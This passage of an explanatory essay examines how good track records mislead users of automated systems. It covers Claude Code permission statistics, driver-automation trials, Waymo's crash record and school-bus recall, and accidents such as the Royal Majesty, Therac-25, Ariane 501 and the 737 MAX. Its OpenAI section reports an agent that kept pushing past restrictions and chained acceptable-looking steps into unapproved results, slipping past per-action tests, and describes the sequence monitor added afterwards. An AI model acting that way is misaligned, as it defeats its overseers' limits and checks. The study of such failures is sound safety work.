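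Better models could also explain some of the trend. Anthropic released new versions of its top model in November 2025 and February 2026, so a heavy user's later sessions often ran on a better agent than the earlier ones. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. People have less reason to intervene when the agent fails less often. Anthropic argues that better models are not the whole explanation, because the longest turns grew steadily from under 25 minutes to over 45 instead of jumping when a new model came out. But we would also expect steady growth if people discovered each model's new abilities gradually, as Gans's theory suggests they would.

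The work people did with Claude Code also changed between October 2025 and April 2026. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, and the estimated market value of the average session's task rose by 27%. Anthropic names harder tasks and the default setting as possible reasons for the trends in supervision.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people approve requests without reading them. That may be right, but careful users would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, so they do object when asked about something larger.

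Anthropic published these figures to explain a change to the default mode. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans run in a mode where a second program screens each action and blocks those it classifies as risky. A user who never changes the settings now supervises less than before, so comparing figures from before and after that date would partly measure the company's decision rather than users' trust.

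### Drivers after a month with partial automation

Field trials with cars avoid several of these problems, because researchers can film the same drivers in the same car from the first day. In Reagan, Teoh and colleagues' *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), 20 volunteers drove either a Range Rover Evoque with adaptive cruise control or a Volvo S90 that also had Pilot Assist, which adds steering to keep the car in the middle of its lane. Drivers have to keep watching the road with both systems. Drivers counted as disengaged if they took their hands off the wheel, used a phone or operated the car's electronics.

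In a trial by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), drivers at first showed about as much disengagement with automation as without it. After a month, they were more than twice as likely to show disengagement with Pilot Assist as at the beginning, according to the institute's summary, *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. Adaptive cruise control alone had a smaller effect.

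If the volunteers had simply grown used to the car or forgotten about the cameras, they should have become just as inattentive when driving manually. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the second part of the earlier trial, drivers were more likely to handle devices or let go of the wheel with Pilot Assist than when driving manually. Such comparisons need similar roads, since people tend to use automation on motorways. *Behavior change over time when driving with adaptive cruise control* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2022), which reports a related trial with ten volunteers and adaptive cruise control only, therefore covers only motorway driving above 25 miles per hour in its analysis.

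"Twice as likely" doesn't show how much of the time drivers were disengaged, and the sample of 20 volunteers is small. Drivers with their hands off the wheel may also be watching the road closely. One trial that tracked drivers' head movements for twelve weeks found no change over time, although head position turned out to be a poor guide to attention. These trials are also short compared with the years that people keep a car. The longer home trial in the AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior Under Partial Vehicle Automation* followed 30 drivers for only six to eight weeks.

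A shift towards watching and intervening helps drivers less than programmers, because a programmer can usually undo a mistake noticed ten minutes late. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its programming interface were irreversible. But a driver who looks down for two seconds at 70 miles per hour travels about 60 metres before looking back at the road.

### What 220 million driverless miles establish

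Driverless taxis have no human driver who could become inattentive, so their crash record mostly measures the system itself. Waymo, a sister company of Google, has the largest public record. Waymo (2026) reported in June that its cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a driver by the end of March. It compared their crashes with those expected of human drivers in the same areas.

The percentages are easier to judge alongside the number of crashes they are based on. *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) gives the number of crashes that Waymo's cars avoided by this comparison, from which we can estimate the totals.

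| Kind of crash | Reduction | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 94% | 48 | 3 |
| Airbag deployed | 82% | 373 | 67 |
| Any injury | 82% | 862 | 155 |

The evidence is strong for injury crashes in general. If Waymo's benchmark is right, the reduction is probably between about 79% and 85%, allowing only for chance. The range for serious crashes is wider, from about 82% to 99%, because it is based on only three crashes. Waymo's previous update, at 170 million miles, reported a 92% reduction in serious crashes. The rise to 94% is about what we would expect if the count had stayed at three while the miles increased.

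The benchmark is the main uncertainty for common crashes. Waymo did the analysis itself, though its research has passed peer review and federal regulators receive its crash reports. Its fleet drives only on city roads that it has already mapped, a limit that analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also note. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how the cars would perform on country roads or in a city with very different weather.

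The record is too short to support a confident conclusion about deaths. Even with no deaths, 220 million miles would fall short of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires. The death rate on Waymo's streets may differ from the national rate they used, but it would have to be well above the national rate for 220 million miles to be enough. Combining deaths and serious injuries in one category doesn't help much, because a system could prevent most broken bones and still have a rare fault that kills.

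The 220 million miles also come from many versions of the software, so a new fault in the latest version would barely change the overall average if it seldom caused a crash. In 2025, one version had such a fault.

### The school-bus recall

When an American school bus stops for children, with its red lights flashing and stop sign extended, other drivers generally have to stop and wait. In December 2025, Waymo announced a recall because its cars had repeatedly failed to stop. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports that, in the same statement, Waymo said it had twelve times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers. The fault and the safety record can both be true because Waymo knew of no collision caused by the fault, so it did not show up in the crash statistics.

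Waymo explained the cause in the recall notice it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025):

1. The software already had a feature that kept cars from blocking priority vehicles such as buses.
2. A version released on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do.
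3. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes concluded that it was in the bus's way.
4. It then drove on while the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out.

By this account, the feature did no harm around school buses until an update to another part of the software. Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles in July, the month before that update, so the fault couldn't have shown up in those miles. In October, NHTSA opened an investigation over an incident in Atlanta. Because the cars were by then driving about two million miles a week, the agency considered it likely that there had been other similar incidents.

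The Austin school district found that Waymo's self-driving vehicles had been passing its school buses only when it checked its bus cameras after hearing about an incident in Atlanta. Its bus drivers had reported nothing, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. Waymo's monitoring had found an event on 22 September for which police issued no citation. The company later identified 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November, and it updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November.

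In a letter in the regulator's file, the Austin school district counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that software updates were in place, though some of those cars may not have had the update yet. By January the district had counted 23, and a spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that violations had continued after the recall. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. If any of those nine happened before the August release, that release can't have caused them.

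At least one later incident had a different immediate cause. In Austin on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped correctly for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. These details come from the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the same stop. Human drivers break this rule too, so a fair comparison would need their rate as well as Waymo's.

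In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the fix was adequate. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished the update. The fix didn't end the problem, but it may have reduced it greatly. The faulty version was in wide use for about nine weeks, or roughly 18 million miles. If 60% of the incidents came after the fix and were spread over the next 150 million miles, the rate per mile would have fallen by about 80%. If those incidents were bunched in the first few months, the drop would have been smaller.

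Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but those months include the summer holidays, and a citation depends on someone noticing the violation and reporting it. A better measure would be the share of stopped school buses that the cars pass illegally, calculated separately for each software version. By the 3/n rule, 300 stopped buses in a row without a violation would put that share below 1% with 95% confidence. Total mileage can't provide such a limit because it doesn't show how many stopped buses the cars met.

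## Accident reports in which a good record misled

As far as Waymo knew, its school-bus fault injured nobody. After more serious failures, investigators can often examine the equipment, the logs and the people involved closely enough to work out why a system with a good record let its users down. Four questions help to compare such cases:

1. What record did the system have?
2. What did the people relying on it believe?
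3. Which condition was new?
4. What information would have shown the difference?

### A navigation failure that looked normal

On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground off Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, on its way from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board. No one was injured. The ship was about 17 nautical miles west of where its officers thought it was. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the trouble began about an hour after departure, when the cable to the GPS antenna came loose.

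Without satellite signals, the GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, speed and heading. The autopilot steered by these estimates and no longer corrected for wind and current, which pushed the ship west at about half a knot. The ship sailed this way for more than 33 hours, longer than the 24 hours given in Lee and See's summary.

The navigation system had been reliable and accurate since the ship entered service three years earlier. When it had failed before, in episodes that the officers called "chopping", the GPS signal got worse for a few minutes, the map on the radar screen jumped about and an alarm usually sounded. The officers had therefore experienced only GPS failures that were easy to notice. On this voyage, the map stayed steady and no alarm sounded.

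The alarm compared the receiver's position with the autopilot's dead reckoning and sounded if they differed by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, with the same compass and speed data, the two positions were almost identical and both wrong. The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they took it from the same receiver. The invoice operator would make a similar mistake if she checked the agent's payments against a file of purchase orders that the agent had edited.

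The receiver indicated the change with a one-second chirp and the small letters "SOL" and "DR" on its display. But the receiver was in the chart room behind the bridge, and the officers testified that they hadn't seen the letters, although they knew what the letters meant. This was mode confusion, which the 737-300 pilots also experienced.

The companies that made the equipment had also misunderstood each other, though each device worked as its designers intended. Raytheon's receiver marked its positions as invalid when it lost the satellite signal. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, expected a receiver in that state to send blank or unchanging positions, so its engineers hadn't programmed the autopilot to check for the mark.

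A second radio-navigation system, Loran-C, would have shown the error. It gave the correct position at the site of the grounding, and the NTSB found no evidence that it had malfunctioned earlier. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two systems at 5 p.m. and 6 p.m. and found them about a mile apart. This is hard to believe, because at about 7.20 p.m. he probably mistook the buoy the ship was passing for one 15 miles away. The NTSB concluded that the officers weren't deliberately cross-checking.

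It also concluded that they "may have believed" the good GPS record made a second source unnecessary. The word "may" is justified because the second officer, who was on watch when the ship ran aground, had joined it less than six weeks before, so he hadn't seen most of the three-year record himself. He may have trusted the system because his colleagues did, or because the map on the screen always showed the ship on course. When he failed to find the next buoy, he told the captain he had seen it, and later explained that the GPS had shown the ship on track.

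Even the full record was only modest evidence that silent failures were rare. If the ship had sailed every week for three years, about 150 voyages without a silent failure would put an upper bound of 2% per voyage on the rate of such failures, assuming the officers would have noticed one.

### Software that lost its safeguards

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, Therac-25 machines gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits, letters and government files.

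AECL developed the Therac-25's software from the Therac-6's and reused some routines from the Therac-20. In both older machines, the computer was a convenience added to hardware that could work without it and had its own safety mechanisms. AECL relied more on software for safety in the Therac-25 and left out some of the hardware protection. The Therac-20 contained the same software error that Leveson and Turner link to the deaths of two patients in Tyler, Texas, but its hardware kept the error from injuring anyone.

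The older machine's record therefore reflected the software and hardware together. Suppose the software makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 treatments and the hardware stops all but one in 1,000 of those errors. One treatment in 10 million will then injure a patient. If a manufacturer runs the same software on a machine without that hardware, the injury rate will be 1,000 times as high.

After the Therac-25 accidents, the physicist Frank Borger worked out why a Therac-20 in Chicago blew fuses as often as three times a week when new students used it. The students made unusual corrections at the keyboard, some of which triggered the same software error, and the hardware then cut the power. If engineers had counted the blown fuses as possible software failures, the Therac-20's record would have looked much less reassuring.

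In Tyler, the error occurred only if the operator corrected the prescription on the screen within about eight seconds. Operators typed faster with practice, so months of slower typing were no evidence of how the software would handle quicker corrections.

AECL was far more confident than its evidence justified. It excluded remaining software errors from its 1983 safety analysis because, it said, extensive testing had reduced them. The analysis put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justifying the figure. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, then clarified that he meant 2,700 hours of use. Even if no failures occurred in those hours, by the 3/n rule they would only exclude a failure rate above about one in 900 hours.

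The hospitals couldn't make up for this by pooling their experience, because AECL kept them from learning of each other's accidents. In February 1986, it told a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that an overdose was impossible and that there had been no other incidents. By then AECL had investigated an accident in Hamilton, Ontario, and blamed it on a faulty switch, and a patient in Georgia had sued the company over another accident. AECL repeated both claims after the first overdose in Tyler, on 21 March. The hospital there found no electrical fault and put the machine back into service on 7 April, and four days later the machine overdosed another patient.

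### The same code on a different flight path

On 4 June 1996, Europe's new Ariane 5 rocket broke up on its first flight. It used guidance software that had worked well on Ariane 4. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to a part of that software whose only job was to align the guidance system before launch:

1. The alignment function kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. On earlier Ariane rockets, this allowed engineers to restart the countdown quickly after a late interruption. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need it.
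2. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4.
3. About 30 seconds after lift-off, a number related to this speed became too large for the 16-bit format that the software tried to convert it to, which can hold values only up to 32,767.
4. The guidance unit responded by shutting down, as its specification required for any such error. The backup unit ran the same software and had already shut down for the same reason.
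5. The rocket's main computer interpreted the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't occurred. The rocket veered off course and broke apart.

On Ariane 4, the number couldn't get that large, so another thousand successful Ariane 4 flights would have added no evidence about what the code would do on the new flight path. The backup unit helped protect against random hardware faults, but a software error was likely to disable both units because they ran identical software on the same inputs.

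The engineers had identified seven variables at risk of this kind of error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, believing that these were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The Board found no evidence that they had used any flight-path data to check this. The project's partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 flight path out of the guidance unit's requirements.

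The Board presumed that the developers had kept the alignment function because they thought it unwise to change software that worked well. That rule is sensible because changes can introduce faults, as Waymo's update did, but unchanged code can still become unreliable if the rocket around it changes.

A ground test of the guidance unit with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the fault. Engineers had planned to include the real units in simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 they decided to use software models instead. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board considered their reasons technically valid. For example, the test electronics couldn't reproduce the units' precision. The Board still thought it would have been better to accept less precision and test the real units. After the accident, simulations with the actual software and flight path reproduced the failure.

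### A function that pilots had not been told about

Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX could not run a test of that kind and depended on Boeing to tell them what was new. Two of these aircraft crashed, Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people. The MAX was the latest version of an airliner that had been in service since the 1960s. Boeing had added an automatic function, MCAS, that pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the aircraft was flying at too steep an angle to the airflow. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly. In both accidents, it responded to false readings.

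Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its 2019 final report on the Lion Air crash that the lack of information about MCAS in manuals and training had made it harder for the pilots to respond. A US House committee reported in 2020 that the Federal Aviation Administration had approved Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

The pilots' experience with older 737s was a good guide to most of what the MAX did, but it left them with an incomplete understanding of the new aircraft. On an older model, the same sensor failure could produce false warnings, but there was no MCAS to push the nose down.

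Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS activation as a type of fault they already knew how to handle. In a 2019 review, the NTSB found that Boeing had tested this in a simulator by reproducing the nose-down movement, but not the sensor failure that could cause it. The test pilots didn't face the stall warning and the conflicting speed and altitude readings that would have come with a real failure, so their performance only showed how pilots handled an easier task.

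The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same problem on the same aircraft. They switched off the electrical system that moves the tail's stabiliser and completed the flight. According to the Indonesian investigators, the crew's written report mentioned some of the warnings but left out the stall warning and the switches they had used. The next crew therefore knew less about the aircraft's recent problems than they could have.

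After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA told pilots how to respond to the fault. An FAA analysis in December 2018 estimated that without a fix to MCAS, there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The second crash came in March 2019. The Ethiopian pilots switched off the stabiliser's electrical system as instructed, but couldn't move the stabiliser by hand. They switched the system back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

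Ethiopia's final report, published in 2022, attributed the crash to MCAS. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was part of the cause, but said the report should have acknowledged that the pilots could have recovered by following existing procedures. The Ethiopian crash is therefore less clearly a case of missing knowledge than the Indonesian one. But it suggests that a written notice may not be enough to prepare pilots for a fault they have never practised handling.

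### An AI agent that worked for longer than its tests

According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company had allowed limited, monitored internal use of an AI model designed to work on its own for very long periods. The model took unwanted actions that existing tests hadn't captured, and OpenAI paused access before any comparable harm occurred.

OpenAI could draw on those tests and its experience with earlier models. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, but the new one often kept trying. It could also take a series of steps that each looked acceptable but led to a result nobody would have approved. A test that judges one action at a time can miss this. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs.

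Short tests can mislead simply because they are short. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of doing something unwanted in each hour of work. It will pass a one-hour test 99.9% of the time but complete a 100-hour task without incident only about 90% of the time. Testers can allow for this by counting hours instead of tasks. But if the agent only starts to misbehave after ten hours, when it has lost track of an instruction, even 10,000 one-hour tests won't detect the problem.

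OpenAI used the incidents to build new tests, trained the model to keep to its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions and can pause the work. It then replayed a small set of the tasks where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed low in severity. It restored limited access and several weeks later reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

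Those weeks are another short record, and OpenAI doesn't say how many sessions they included. The replay is good evidence that the safeguards help with the kinds of incident OpenAI already knew about, but weaker evidence about others. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and recommends combining tests with limited release, close monitoring and the ability to pause. This is the company's account of its own model, so it may leave out details an outside investigator would have included.

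### Where the record failed and where the mental model did

The table gives short answers to the four questions for each case.

| Case | Record | Mistaken belief | New condition | What would have shown it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Majesty | Three years of reliable navigation | An alarm would sound if GPS failed | The receiver lost its satellites without triggering the alarm | Comparison with Loran-C |
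| Therac-25 | No injuries from the same error on the Therac-20 | Testing had dealt with software errors | Less hardware protection and faster typing | The cause of the Therac-20's blown fuses |
| Ariane 501 | Successful flights on Ariane 4 | The variable couldn't get too large | A faster build-up of horizontal speed | A ground test with Ariane 5 flight data |
| 737 MAX | Long experience with older 737s | Pilots would recognise the fault | MCAS acting on a false sensor reading | A description in the manual and realistic simulator tests |
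| OpenAI's agent | Tests for shorter tasks and experience with earlier models | Existing tests would capture serious misbehaviour | Long, persistent work | Longer tests that judge whole sequences |

The belief in the last row is inferred from OpenAI's decision to allow internal use, because the company doesn't describe what its staff expected.

In each case, the record had a gap and the people relying on the system didn't know enough to fill it. Either a better record or a better understanding of the system might have prevented the accident, so dividing the cases into two types is partly a matter of judgement. Asking whether the record or the understanding would have been easier to improve beforehand helps.

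For Ariane 5 and OpenAI's agent, the problem was the record. The Ariane engineers had a wrong belief about one variable, but a realistic test would have exposed the fault even if they hadn't suspected that variable. OpenAI had even less chance of finding its agent's fault by reasoning, since nobody understands a large AI model well enough to predict all its behaviour over a long task.

The problem for the 737 MAX pilots was an incomplete mental model of the aircraft. A pilot could fly for years without the kind of sensor failure that triggered MCAS, so more ordinary flying was an unreliable way to learn about the system. A description of MCAS and some simulator practice could have taught them about it beforehand. Boeing's engineers knew what MCAS did, but their tests of how pilots would react to it were too easy.

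A misleading record and partial understanding both contributed to the Royal Majesty and Therac-25 accidents. The ship's officers had seen only conspicuous GPS failures, and they probably didn't know that the alarm couldn't detect a silent one. AECL's record came from machines with better protection, and its safety analysis left out the kind of error that the protection had been hiding.

### What can be learned from cases chosen because they failed

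The NTSB would not have written an accident report on the Royal Majesty if the ship had reached Boston. We therefore can't tell from accident reports how often a good record misleads people. To estimate that, we would also need to count the systems with equally good records that kept working. STN Atlas had sold 14 autopilots of the same model to owners of passenger ships, but the NTSB doesn't say how often those ships lost their satellite signal or how often their crews noticed.

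Leveson and Turner suggest that rewriting software may in many cases be safer than reusing it. They may be right, but a collection of accidents can't settle the matter without counts of how many projects reused software and how many wrote new software. Suppose that 1,000 projects reuse proven software and 1% of them have an accident, while 100 projects write new software and 5% have one. Ten of the fifteen accidents would involve reused software, even though the accident rate would be five times higher for new software.

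Hindsight also makes warning signs look clearer than they were. In experiments published in 1975, Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew how an event had turned out thought the outcome had been more predictable than others did. Investigators of the Ariane accident knew which variable to look at, but the engineers had to find it themselves. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board acknowledged that reviewers of such a programme deal with thousands of potential failures and that errors of this type aren't easy to detect.

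Hindsight is less of a problem when we know what was normal at the time. The Royal Majesty's second officer testified that on earlier trips he had seen the buoys in these traffic lanes both by eye and on radar. He suggested that the radar might have missed the second buoy, but not seeing it should have struck him as unusual, even though he couldn't know how the voyage would end.

Accident reports are strongest on technical mechanisms, because investigators can often reproduce them. Simulations reproduced the Ariane failure, and tests of the Royal Majesty's receiver confirmed that it sent estimated positions when the antenna cable was disconnected. The evidence on the Therac-25 is less complete. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that there was never an official investigation, and she and Turner had to infer much about AECL's software development from letters and other documents.

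Claims about what people believed are even weaker, since they often rest on testimony from people who had jobs or lawsuits to worry about. It is well established that the Royal Majesty's receiver gave the autopilot wrong positions, but the claim that three years of good service made the officers careless is a plausible interpretation.

One well-documented accident is enough to disprove a general rule. The Royal Majesty grounding disproves the rule that two positions that agree must be right, and the Ariane 501 failure disproves the rule that a backup will work when the main unit fails. Estimating how often these rules fail requires other data.

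The next accident is unlikely to repeat the last one exactly, as Leveson and Turner warn, so an operator learns more from an accident's mechanism than from its details. The Royal Majesty's receiver lost its source of information and continued with estimates. If the invoice agent lost its connection to the exchange-rate service, it might similarly keep converting payments at last week's rates without alerting anyone. The operator could test this by switching off payments, disconnecting the service and observing what the agent does.
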